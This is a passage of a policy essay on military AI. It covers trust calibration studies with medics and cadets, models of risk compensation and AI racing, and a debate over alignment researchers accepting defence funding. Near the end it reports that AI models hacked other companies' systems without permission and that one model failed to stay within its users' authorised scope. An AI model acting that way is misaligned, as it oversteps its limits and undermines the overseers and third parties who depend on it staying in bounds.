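DARPA (2022) planned to include a human professional among the decision-makers and to hide which ones were algorithms. Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, reports in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* that participants in British trials in October 2025 learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI. Hiding this keeps general feelings about AI from affecting a medic's choice of decision-maker. The choice then shows whose judgement the medic prefers, but not whether the medic would knowingly leave a patient to a machine.

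*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, undated slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues from the evaluation team, reports results from 64 American military medical staff. Participants trusted an algorithm more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between an algorithm matched to a profile and an unmatched one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

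That 85% is also the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase, up from 60%. The figure comes from a forced choice between two algorithms. Medics who would never delegate triage to either still had to pick one, so it doesn't measure how many would delegate at all.

DARPA (2024) described the goal as AI that people are "willing to trust" and would "not be foolish" to trust. The experiments measure willingness well and show a weak kind of calibration, since medics tended to prefer algorithms that actually shared their priorities. But a medic who favours his own unit may prefer an algorithm that does the same, even though the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. That shared preference would not make a wounded prisoner any safer. An algorithm could also share all of a medic's priorities and still misread an injury.

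The critics' argument fits the programme's aims fairly well. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), a DARPA-funded study, quotes the programme's aim of "fielding" algorithms that can take over decisions with the human "off-the-loop". Kitware says the second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity. But triage software is a poor example of a weapon, and if it works, delegating decisions to it could save lives when there are too few medics.

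### Right advice and wrong advice

Other experiments use tasks with a right answer, so researchers can check whether people's trust is well judged. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

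After answering, most participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They read that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Whether the advice was right also varied at random. A control group received no advice.

People with a moderate background in AI relied on it the most. Their predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge made the moderate group overconfident.

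But changing an answer is only a mistake if the advice is wrong, so this curve shows reliance, not calibration. More direct evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. When those with little AI background changed an answer, the change was right about half the time, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background.

Describing the algorithm as extensively tested also made people about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer. The "tested" algorithm was no more accurate than the other one, so people trusted it more without it being any more trustworthy.

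In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The results below cover AI advice on the easier aircraft, where participants could check the answer themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
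| Rejected right advice, as a share of trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. They did not reject more right advice, as we would expect if they were simply more stubborn. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores and AI background, which suggests that military training may help. But the two surveys were three years apart and the cadets were volunteers, so other explanations are possible.

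The figures for rejecting right advice are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each saw five easier aircraft, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which makes about 524 trials with advice. The algorithm should have contradicted the cadet in only about half of those, yet the analysis counts 516, so it seems to include many trials in which cadets kept a right answer that the algorithm had confirmed. The figures for following wrong advice don't have this problem, because participants could follow it only by changing their answer.

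The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the matched civilians hardly reacted. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of justified confidence. The extra reliance brought no benefit in the experiment because the label was unrelated to accuracy. In service it would help only if the tests behind the label were thorough, which is less certain now that the Pentagon has halved its central test office. The finding also partly supports the critics, since it suggests that future officers rely more on a system when they have evidence that it was tested.

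A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct labels in a row may have stopped checking by the time a wrong one appears.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Recent studies give limited support to the idea that operators are more likely to spot a bad AI recommendation if they can see the reasons for it. Smith and colleagues gave 263 civilians a simulated triage task with explanations on display, explanations behind a button, or no explanations. Trust was somewhat lower without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). Explanations had the most effect when participants already agreed with the AI, so they seem to reinforce trust more than create it. If so, an operator who agrees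 with a wrong recommendation would become more confident in it.

Visual presentation may have a similar effect. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people were more willing to delegate to the AI when they saw information as a graph. The results were too imprecise to show whether the graph made mismatches between how much people trusted the AI and how much they said they would delegate to it more or less common. Even if trust and delegation matched, that would not show that the AI deserved the trust.

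A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti is more encouraging about designs that make people do some of the checking. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of it, the most effective designs get people to think critically and verify answers independently, whereas explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The aircraft experiments had one such feature, since participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so software that shows its recommendation first might produce more over-reliance than these experiments found.

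Confidence scores are another option. DAIS, a British and American research alliance that includes defence laboratories, IBM and universities, recommends AI that shows users what it does not know as well as what it knows. Its paper *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems* says this would help users understand when not to trust an output. It also says the work would let defence adopt AI that learns at the "pace of the fight", so this research, too, serves both better-judged trust and adoption.

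A confidence score helps only if it distinguishes good labels from bad ones. In the worked example, a recogniser that reported 98% confidence in clear air and 58% in dust would help the operator judge when to rely on it. A recogniser that always reported 90% would be just as well calibrated statistically, but its score would not help the operator decide which labels to reject. Even when the score is useful, operators may not act on it if they are tired or have only seconds to decide.

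### What a safety-minded funder should measure

*Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* notes that researchers have measured trust through questionnaires, eye movements, skin responses and whether people use a system, and that these measures often disagree. Salehi and colleagues (2024) had 177 experts try AI systems built to score high or low on a trust scorecard. The high-scoring systems generally earned better ratings, and these ratings correlated closely with how much people trusted the systems, but the researchers warn that high ratings may not lead to better joint performance by human and machine.

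A funder who cares about safety should therefore ask for two error counts, one for wrong advice that operators accepted, as in the Patriot case, and one for right advice that they rejected, as in the Vincennes case. A combined count would hide this difference. Researchers can get both counts by planting errors in simulated missions, where they know the right answers. The simulations should include long shifts and time pressure. Researchers should also record who would have been harmed by each error, because a false alarm can waste a missile or kill a family.

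An evaluation should then compare the team with the operator alone and with the system alone. In the worked example, the calibrated operator made 56 errors using the recogniser, while the recogniser alone made 100 and the operator alone made 200. If a team does worse than the system alone, the human check is adding errors, and if it does worse than the operator alone, the operator would make fewer errors without the system.

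Adoption rates, trust ratings and delegation preferences are useful for finding out why people ignore a good system, but a funder shouldn't accept a rise in any of them as success. To tell the two kinds of research apart, a funder can ask before the work begins whether the researchers would count a fall in reliance on an unreliable system as a good result. For triage and other decisions without an agreed right answer, the funder could also ask how the patients fared, including those from outside the medic's own unit.

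## Whether safer systems can raise total harm

Total harm can rise even if an operator makes fewer mistakes per strike, because commanders may respond by ordering more strikes. The critics' third premise is that the added use outweighs the safety gained. That depends on how often a force uses the system, how much harm each use does, and what the force would have done instead.

### Counting the extra strikes

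Suppose a force uses a system *N*₁ times before an improvement and *N*₂ times afterwards, and the average harm per use changes from *p*₁ to *p*₂. Let *q* be the harm of the method that each extra use replaces. The change in total harm is then:

*N*₂*p*₂ − *N*₁*p*₁ − (*N*₂ − *N*₁)*q*

In a hypothetical case, a drone carries out 100 strikes a month and kills an average of 0.10 civilians per strike, or 10 a month. Researchers halve the rate to 0.05. The commander then trusts the drone more and orders 300 strikes a month, which kill 15 civilians. If the extra 200 strikes don't replace other attacks, *q* is zero and the improvement leads to 5 more civilian deaths a month. If they replace artillery strikes that would have killed an average of 0.06 civilians each, the force avoids 12 deaths from artillery, and the monthly total falls by 7.

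The break-even value of *q* is 0.025. So total harm falls if more than about 42% of the extra strikes replace artillery and the rest are new. If every extra strike replaces something more harmful than the improved drone, total harm falls however much use grows.

A strike can also prevent harm when no other weapon would have been available, for example by stopping an attack on a village. That would raise *q* too. Commanders have an incentive to say that their strikes prevent attacks, and outsiders can rarely check these claims.

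The comparison also has to allow for strikes that hit their target without achieving anything. The National Interest's *Are Smart Bombs Actually Killing More Civilians?* illustrates such an argument by the military analyst Amos Fox. Suppose a precise strike kills one civilian and a conventional strike kills two, but it takes five precise strikes to achieve what one conventional strike would. The precise weapon halves the deaths per strike but raises the total from two to five. Each precise strike replaces only a fifth of a conventional one, so *q* is 0.4, not 2. The example is hypothetical and doesn't show how often precise strikes fail in this way.

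According to an article in The Conversation, the harm per strike depends on accuracy, but also on the bomb's size, the aircrew's training, the quality of the intelligence and the surroundings. A guidance kit can bring a 2,000-pound bomb to within 10 to 30 metres of its target, but the bomb can kill people several hundred metres away.

Who chooses the targets also matters. According to The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, the Saudi-led air campaign in Yemen targeted civilians less for a time after the murder of Jamal Khashoggi brought more scrutiny, then more when UN monitoring weakened. Saudi and Emirati aircraft flying under American control in Syria kept more narrowly to military targets. If scrutiny explains these differences, then *p* can rise or fall a lot without any change in how well the weapons work.

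### A model of risk compensation

Risk compensation means using a thing more, or more dangerously, because it has become safer. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out a simple model of the effect. The essay's example is a company whose AI might cause an existential catastrophe, but the same mathematics would suit anyone who risks one very bad outcome for a benefit that grows with use. The model works as follows:

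1. People outside the company do an amount *S* of safety work.
2. The company sees *S* and chooses *C*, which measures how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it.
3. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is *P* = e^(−*C*/*S*), which falls as *C* rises and is higher when *S* is higher.
4. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the company. Any other outcome is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better it would be to have no AI at all than to suffer the catastrophe.

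The company therefore maximises (*C* + *k*)e^(−*C*/*S*). The derivative with respect to *C* is e^(−*C*/*S*)[1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*], which is zero when *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is less than *k*, the company does best to deploy nothing. Otherwise the probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*)), which falls as *S* rises whenever *k* is positive. The table shows the results for *k* = 1.

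| Safety work, *S* | Chosen capability, *C* | Probability of no catastrophe | The same, if *C* can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

Without a limit on *C*, more safety work always makes a catastrophe more likely. When *S* goes from 2 to 4, the risk of catastrophe rises from 39% to 53%, but the company accepts this because its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89.

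The essay explains this by comparing safety work to a price cut. Because *P* depends only on *C* divided by *S*, doubling *S* lets the company have twice the capability at the same risk, and the company responds by increasing capability. If *k* is zero, it exactly doubles *C*, and the probability of avoiding a catastrophe stays at about 0.37 whatever the level of safety. If *k* is positive, the company more than doubles *C*. It was cautious at first because it had *k* to lose and little to gain, and *k* matters less as the gains grow.

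The exponential formula is not essential. If the survival probability is 1 − *C*²/*S* and *k* is zero, the company chooses a level of capability that leaves a two-thirds chance of survival, whatever the value of *S*. The important assumption is that safety work helps most at high levels of capability. If the work made a modest system safer but did not make a more powerful one safe enough to be attractive, the company would compensate less.

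For an armed force, *k* would reflect how well it could manage without the system. A force with good crewed aircraft has a high *k* and can leave an unreliable drone unused. A force on the verge of defeat may have a *k* near or below zero, and would fly the drone anyway. In the model, safety work raises the risk of catastrophe for the force with a high *k* and lowers it for a force with a negative *k*.

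Misjudging the risk makes the outcome worse. Suppose the company believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they have. It then chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *S* = 4 and *k* = 1, capability is 7 instead of 3, and the probability of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 0.47 to 0.17. Research that raises trust without raising trustworthiness has this effect, which is another reason to prefer calibrated trust.

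### Limits on use

The last column of the table is U-shaped. When *C* can't exceed 3, safety work raises the risk until *S* reaches 4 and lowers it after that. *S* has to reach 6 before the probability of avoiding a catastrophe returns to 0.61, its value at *S* = 2.

The essay gives aeroplanes as an example. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes. The first improvements made flying common enough for crashes to become a problem. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly in response.

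Military use has several limits of this kind, such as the number of aircraft, crews and missiles. Auto GCAS is probably on the safe side of the U. F-16 squadrons were already flying, so software that prevented crashes could not increase flying by much, and any added flying should have offset little of the safety gain. An autonomous weapon that commanders don't yet dare to use would be on the other side, where the first improvements could bring it into service while it was still fairly dangerous.

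Some limits move as a system improves. A commander who runs out of senior enemy officers to strike can approve strikes on junior ones, so a targeting system may have no fixed limit on use. A limit on errors can also allow use to grow. The earlier limit of 20 false marks let the commander turn the recogniser's whole improvement into military capability, which is a case of complete risk compensation. A limit on the number of strikes or the kinds of target would have kept more of the benefit for civilians.

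The critics' third premise therefore depends partly on their first. A reader of the essay pointed out that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", with people holding back because of the danger. If militaries field systems regardless, as they seem to have done with much decision-support software, they are already near the limit of how much they would use them, and safety work should reduce harm. Critics can't argue that the Pentagon ignores a lack of assurance and also that better assurance would greatly increase its use of the same system. They could make the two arguments about different systems, such as targeting software and fully autonomous aircraft.

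### Rivalry between developers

Competition gives developers another reason to turn a safety improvement into performance. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web tool for exploring AI competition, uses a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues. In the model, a company can build a more capable system by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough would make every company safer if performance stayed the same, but each company can also use it to build a riskier, more capable system and get ahead of its rivals, which can wipe out the safety benefit.

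Here too, the outcome depends on whether companies are holding back on performance. If they are already pushing it as far as they can afford, a safety improvement reduces risk. If they are holding back, a small improvement may encourage them to be more reckless, and only a large one is sure to help. The model therefore implies, somewhat oddly, that safety research does the most good among careless companies.

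Total risk can end up higher than before the breakthrough, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. It happens only if the improvement works at all levels of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. That counts against a strong version of the critics' premise, at least for companies. Even so, a research grant would be poorly spent if competition cancelled the safety gain.

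In more recent models, the effect of safety research depends on the type of research and the number of rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both face a risk of disaster that grows as the leader gets further past it. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Research that makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold could therefore encourage racing, while research that makes the threshold rise faster should discourage it, because firms can then make good progress without exceeding the threshold.

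Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a firm can't tell at once whether its rival has kept to a safe pace. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a related problem when the risk is high relative to profits. Each firm would then stop if and only if the other did, but if they can't observe each other well, each may keep going in the hope that its rival will stop first. Assurance methods might help with this if they let a rival check what a developer has built, but not if only the developer can use them.

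The effect of money is also uncertain. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at a wide range of mental work). Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, more competitors increase both speed and the risk of disaster. Giving each firm more resources always increases speed, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that when there are few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms can invest in safety as well as speed.

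Some supporters of defence-funded research might reply that they are helping the more careful side. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a model in which subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm. By analogy, an American researcher would need to believe that the US military is much more careful than its rivals.

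### Rivalry between states

The formal model closest to the critics' argument is in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). In the model, two states compete for a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which may rise by one after each round. In every round, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better.

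A more powerful version of the technology gives a state a better chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both sides, such as an accidental nuclear war. The technology is perfectly safe at the third level of knowledge, so a state that waits may reach that level or may lose to a rival that didn't wait. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between the two states.

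In one numerical example, *e* is 0.3, one state starts a level ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state uses it. The table shows what the states do at different levels of risk from the most powerful version. If the game has several stable outcomes, the table lists the one with the lowest overall risk.

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | The leader | The laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up |
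|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Uses its most powerful version | Uses its most powerful version | Use their most powerful version |
| About 17% to 20% | Uses a weaker version | Waits | Use their most powerful version |
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Use a weaker version |

Suppose research reduces the technology's risk from 21% to 16%. Both states now use it immediately instead of waiting, so the overall chance of disaster rises. If research continues and brings the risk close to 5%, the states behave no more recklessly than they did at 16%, so the overall chance falls. The overall chance of disaster is therefore highest if research stops partway.

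Greater enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. But it also makes safety research more likely to help, because bitter rivals are willing to use very dangerous technology anyway. If enmity (*e*) is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the technology has to be riskier before either state shows restraint. The critics' premise is therefore more plausible when rivals can tolerate losing.

A state that has fallen behind can be especially dangerous. If it is hostile enough and its weaker technology has a decent chance of success, it may gamble on using that technology before making it safe. The leader may then take more risks to end the race first. Catching up can make the laggard more cautious, since it can achieve the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding from this that outsiders should help laggards, and suggest that reducing hostility may be a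 better policy.

Applying the model to weapons, they wrote in 2022 that major powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, and that partial advances in safety might persuade governments to deploy AI weapons while substantial risks remained. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a result until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on the safety of a less powerful version so that states use it instead. They don't conclude that safety research on weapons is always harmful.

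The thresholds of 17% and 20% come from chosen parameters and are not estimates for a real weapon. The model covers disasters that both rivals want to avoid and leaves out civilians near a target. Stafford and colleagues did find similar results when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, as when a new aircraft crashes. A government that doesn't much mind an accident because it mainly kills foreigners will show less restraint to begin with, so safety research has less restraint to erode.

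### An experiment on racing

People in a race may not behave as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this with 338 online participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants, who each acted as a company developing a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. Against a safe rival, an unsafe choice earned 2.4 units and a safe choice 1; against an unsafe rival, they earned 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied.

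Players who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose all their earnings. The probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose it in six of nine rounds faced a 40% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but the averages were almost identical. They also expected players' general attitudes to risk to predict their choices, but those attitudes did not.

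The result makes some sense given the rules. Even at the highest maximum risk, a player who made one unsafe choice in nine rounds, against a rival who made none, would win the whole prize with a 10% risk of losing it. Each unsafe choice added little risk, and a rival could always make one more.

Comparing the 60% and 90% groups also roughly tests risk compensation, because only the danger differed. Players did not detectably make more unsafe choices when the danger was lower. If they behaved the same way in both groups, the lower maximum cut their risk of a setback by a third. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common in the 10% group, which would fit risk compensation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after the first round. The researchers added that group later, so it was not part of the original comparison.

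The rival's previous choice mattered more. In one analysis, players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but the evidence for this is weaker, despite the paper's title. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they caution that the patterns may not be causal.

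They also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. Always choosing unsafe development did best at a maximum of 10%, while starting safe and then copying the rival did best at 90%. The simulation therefore predicts more compensation than the players clearly showed. Races averaged about nine rounds, which may have been too few for players to learn that unsafe development had become less dangerous.

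The experiment supports the general worry that one side's recklessness spreads to the other. It doesn't show that competition makes people reckless, because it had no comparison group of players without rivals. It also provides little evidence about civilian harm, since only the player could suffer a setback. A military version would need a third person who lost money when the players were careless.

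### Why the gain may outlast the extra use

Complete compensation seems to be rare in practice. *Notes on risk compensation* reports that many studies since Peltzman's have found little or no compensation, and concludes that it is probably partial in most cases. The evidence is strongest for NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where a little extra speed can win a race. Ordinary drivers and airlines gain much less from taking extra risks. Combat is probably more like a car race than an airline flight, because a small advantage can decide who survives, but much military work, such as transport and maintenance, is more like running an airline.

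Compensation also takes time. Drivers need years to notice that cars have become safer, and armed forces need time to buy more drones and change their procedures. Until they do, each improvement reduces harm. The delay makes compensation hard to detect, so a researcher learns little from seeing no increase in use a month after publishing a safety method. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of release would shorten the delay for software, but aircraft would still take years to build.

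Greater capability can make a developer more careful. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a responsible developer that deploys AI under pressure, for example because a competitor is a year behind. If each extra unit of capability is worth less than the last, such a developer puts more into safety as it becomes more powerful, because it has less to gain from moving faster. A force with a comfortable lead might similarly test its drones for longer or accept stricter limits on where they fly.

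The earlier model of risk compensation gives some support to this reasoning. Suppose the benefit of capability grows only with its logarithm, so the payoff is ln(1 + *C*) + *k* instead of *C* + *k*. With *k* = 1, the probability of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 0.80 when *S* is 2 to 0.73 when *S* is 10, then rises to 0.85 when *S* is 1,000. In this version, safety work eventually helps even without any limit on use, but only after a huge amount of it.

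Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives two reasons for caution about its own argument. First, advances spread to competitors through products, new employees, conversations and hacking, so a developer may lose its lead before it can use it to improve safety. Second, many developers act under pressure from regulators, staff or the public, who may not ask for the measures that reduce risk most. For example, a military that mainly wants to reassure a parliamentary committee could choose a well-documented review over a better recogniser.

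Assurance research might also help people agree on how dangerous a system is. The reader who raised the point about restraint also argued that much technical safety work does this, and that a reckless outlier is a major risk when people disagree. This is a good argument for measuring the danger. If tests convinced both the US and Chinese armed forces that a type of autonomous weapon often attacked the wrong target, neither would need to worry as much about the other fielding it first. But the results would have to be credible to both sides, which a classified American report would not be.

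### What nobody has measured

No one appears to have published an estimate, for any military AI system, of how many extra uses resulted from better assurance. Such an estimate would have to separate the effect of assurance from the effects of a new war, a larger budget or an order to move faster. Records of how often a force used a system before and after an improvement would help, but comparing similar units with and without the improvement would be much better.

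The harm per use is equally uncertain. The officers who described Lavender gave a figure for how often its selections were correct, which doesn't measure how many civilians died per strike. Even if the system had chosen the right person every time, the army could have killed his family in each strike. The Air Force has counted the pilots Auto GCAS saved, but that count measures a different kind of harm and doesn't show whether pilots took more risks afterwards.

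*q* may be the hardest value to estimate, because it depends on what a commander would have done without the system. Researchers could ask commanders to plan the same exercise with and without the system, then count how many strikes were new and how many replaced something else. They could also vary the system's reliability to see how much its use depends on safety. Commanders might be more restrained in an exercise than in a war, so the estimate of extra strikes would probably be too low.

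No one has shown how much more commanders would use AI if safety were no concern, or how quickly a rival would respond to a safer American system. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) quantifies the incentive to race, which it divides into impatience, the harm that falls on others and the contest for the prize. But its numbers come from a model of a race between AI developers, and can't be applied to a race between two air forces.

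Without these measurements, the premise is most plausible when commanders are keeping a weapon out of use because it is unreliable, a modest improvement would make it just reliable enough to field, and it would mostly carry out strikes that would not otherwise happen. It is least plausible when the improved system is already in heavy use or mostly replaces a more harmful weapon. The drone in the first example could fit either case, depending on whether its 200 extra strikes replace artillery.

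## Arguments among alignment researchers over defence money

The critics' fourth premise is that turning down defence money would change the outcome. Even if assured weapons do more harm in total, a researcher who turns the money down may not prevent any of that harm. Alignment researchers argued about this in March 2026, when AE Studio advertised AICRAFT on LessWrong. The project was small enough that the effect of one person's refusal would be fairly clear.

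### What AICRAFT offered

AE Studio planned to choose six researchers and have its engineers spend at least 60 hours testing each one's idea in a two-week sprint. Each researcher would put in about four hours, mostly in planning and demonstration sessions, and receive a $1,000 stipend and a written report. AE Studio could then recommend promising projects to DARPA for a three-month extension. The application was mainly a 500-word abstract and took less than ten minutes.

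AE Studio judged the proposals itself. Mike Vaiana, who works there, said he hesitated to be too concrete about what it was looking for. He wanted ideas that could do a lot for alignment if they worked, and that would otherwise go untested because the researcher's employer or the usual funders weren't interested.

The six sprints add up to roughly 360 hours of engineering, or nine weeks' work for one person, plus $6,000 in stipends. That is too little to contribute much to a weapon. But AE Studio also described AICRAFT as DARPA's first direct engagement with alignment researchers, and hoped that its success would lead to government spending beyond what private philanthropy can provide. A critic could therefore consider the sprints harmless and still object to the government spending they were meant to encourage.

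AE Studio promised decisions by late April. It doesn't appear to have published the names of the six researchers, their results, or whether any project won an extension. Vaiana has since announced a new government-funded programme, again with six researchers, two-week sprints and a chance of longer funding. Some part of the government evidently thought the format was worth funding again, but that isn't much evidence about whether the ideas worked.

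### The exchange beneath the announcement

Rorvig, who described himself as strongly anti-war, objected that militaries are the worst actors when it comes to misuse. He didn't think an AI safety forum should welcome such a post, least of all while the United States was, in his view, violating international law in Iran and Venezuela. He also rejected the idea that alignment to a military is a kind of safety, and wanted AI systems to have firm moral principles of their own, such as peace and lawful behaviour. In another comment, he argued that the field will have to redefine "safety" and "alignment" in terms of moral conduct, or people will go on feeling that it ignores most of the problems they care about.

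Vaiana replied sympathetically. He had once refused to take part in an experiment on a living fly's brain because he couldn't be sure the fly wasn't suffering. But he pointed out that AICRAFT was basic research, like the projects the National Science Foundation funds, and said that sharing Rorvig's values didn't mean the work shouldn't happen.

The commenter who argued that refusal would only leave the department with worse-aligned systems was much blunter, accusing Rorvig of "optimizing for the feeling of clean hands". This commenter thought all that mattered was whether the research would make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. They dismissed Rorvig's principled AI as a wish, arguing that nobody can align a model by writing "be good" into its training objective.

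That dismissal goes too far, because AI companies already train models to refuse some requests according to written principles. The training is unreliable, and AE Studio notes on its website that people jailbreak new models within hours of release. Rorvig's proposal therefore also needs alignment research, to make models follow the principles when people try to get around them. He and his critics disagree more about who should choose the principles. The Pentagon is unlikely to choose his, since it has told its officials to use models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications.

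The commenter's test also leaves out much of what worried Rorvig. If a commander orders an unlawful strike and a perfectly aligned system carries it out, people die, but this is not the kind of catastrophe alignment researchers usually have in mind. Research could therefore pass the test and still make such strikes easier.

### Would somebody else do the work?

People who say the work will happen anyway may mean that the department will build AI systems without alignment researchers, which is almost certainly true. They may also mean that somebody else would do the same research, which is less clear. AE Studio implied that nobody else would when it asked for ideas that would otherwise go untested.

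If someone else would do the research equally well, a researcher's choice to accept or refuse the money changes neither the harm nor the benefit. A researcher can't reasonably use replaceability to dismiss the harm while still claiming credit for the benefit. The blunt commenter avoided this contradiction by claiming that refusal does make a difference, which concedes the critics' fourth premise. Whether refusal would make things worse depends on whether better-aligned systems do less harm in total, which the third premise disputes.

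One researcher's refusal to join AICRAFT would have changed very little. Suppose 40 people applied (an invented figure) and each idea had a 2% chance of working. If one of the six chosen researchers withdrew, AE Studio would take the seventh on its list, and the chance that at least one idea worked would stay at about 11%. If 35 of the 40 withdrew, one place would stay empty, and the chance would fall only to about 10%.

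These figures assume the ideas are about equally promising. If one researcher had an unusually good idea that nobody else was likely to think of, withholding it would matter much more.

Refusal has more effect when many people act together. In 2018, Google employees campaigned for the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which was developing image recognition for military drones. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, credit the campaign with slowing Google's move towards the military. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and made its successor a permanent programme in 2026. The employees changed what Google did for several years, but it is much harder to say how far they delayed the software.

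A boycott by alignment researchers might work better than one by engineers who can write image-recognition software, because there are far fewer alignment researchers. AICRAFT assumed that alignment expertise, unlike general engineering talent, is scarce in America. But a boycott could slow the fielding of AI only if the department would wait for the missing research, and its record with decision-support software suggests that it often wouldn't.

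### Does the military want alignment more than companies do?

AE Studio argued that military requirements would advance alignment research because armed forces can't field deceptive or unpredictable systems, and so will pay to solve problems that matter to everyone. One commenter added that the defence department has an incentive to solve alignment that the leading AI companies currently lack.

The best objection is that the department can often field AI with less assurance. Hegseth's strategy treats imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than delay, and American forces have already used a language model to help choose targets. They can also keep a human in charge, limit a system to simple tasks or accept a certain number of mistakes, all of which are usually easier than finding out what a model's objectives are.

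Companies have shown more of this incentive than the commenter allowed. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI gave up or postponed the income from a new flagship model because of much the same fault that, according to AE Studio, would keep a system out of military service.

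One shelved model doesn't show that companies have the stronger incentive overall. OpenAI was under unusual pressure because it and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models had hacked into other companies' systems without permission. OpenAI had also trained the model before discovering the problem, and a company can shelve a product without paying for the research that would fix it. The Pentagon may also have held back unreliable systems without announcing it. Still, the case shows that militaries aren't the only organizations that have to care whether their AI stays within bounds.

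An incentive is also of limited use to an organisation that lacks the right expertise. Forlini (2026), in *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps*, reported that an OpenAI safety researcher saw a wide divide between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers. Defence agencies employ many people who know how to contain hostile software, so they may be able to offer expertise as well as money.

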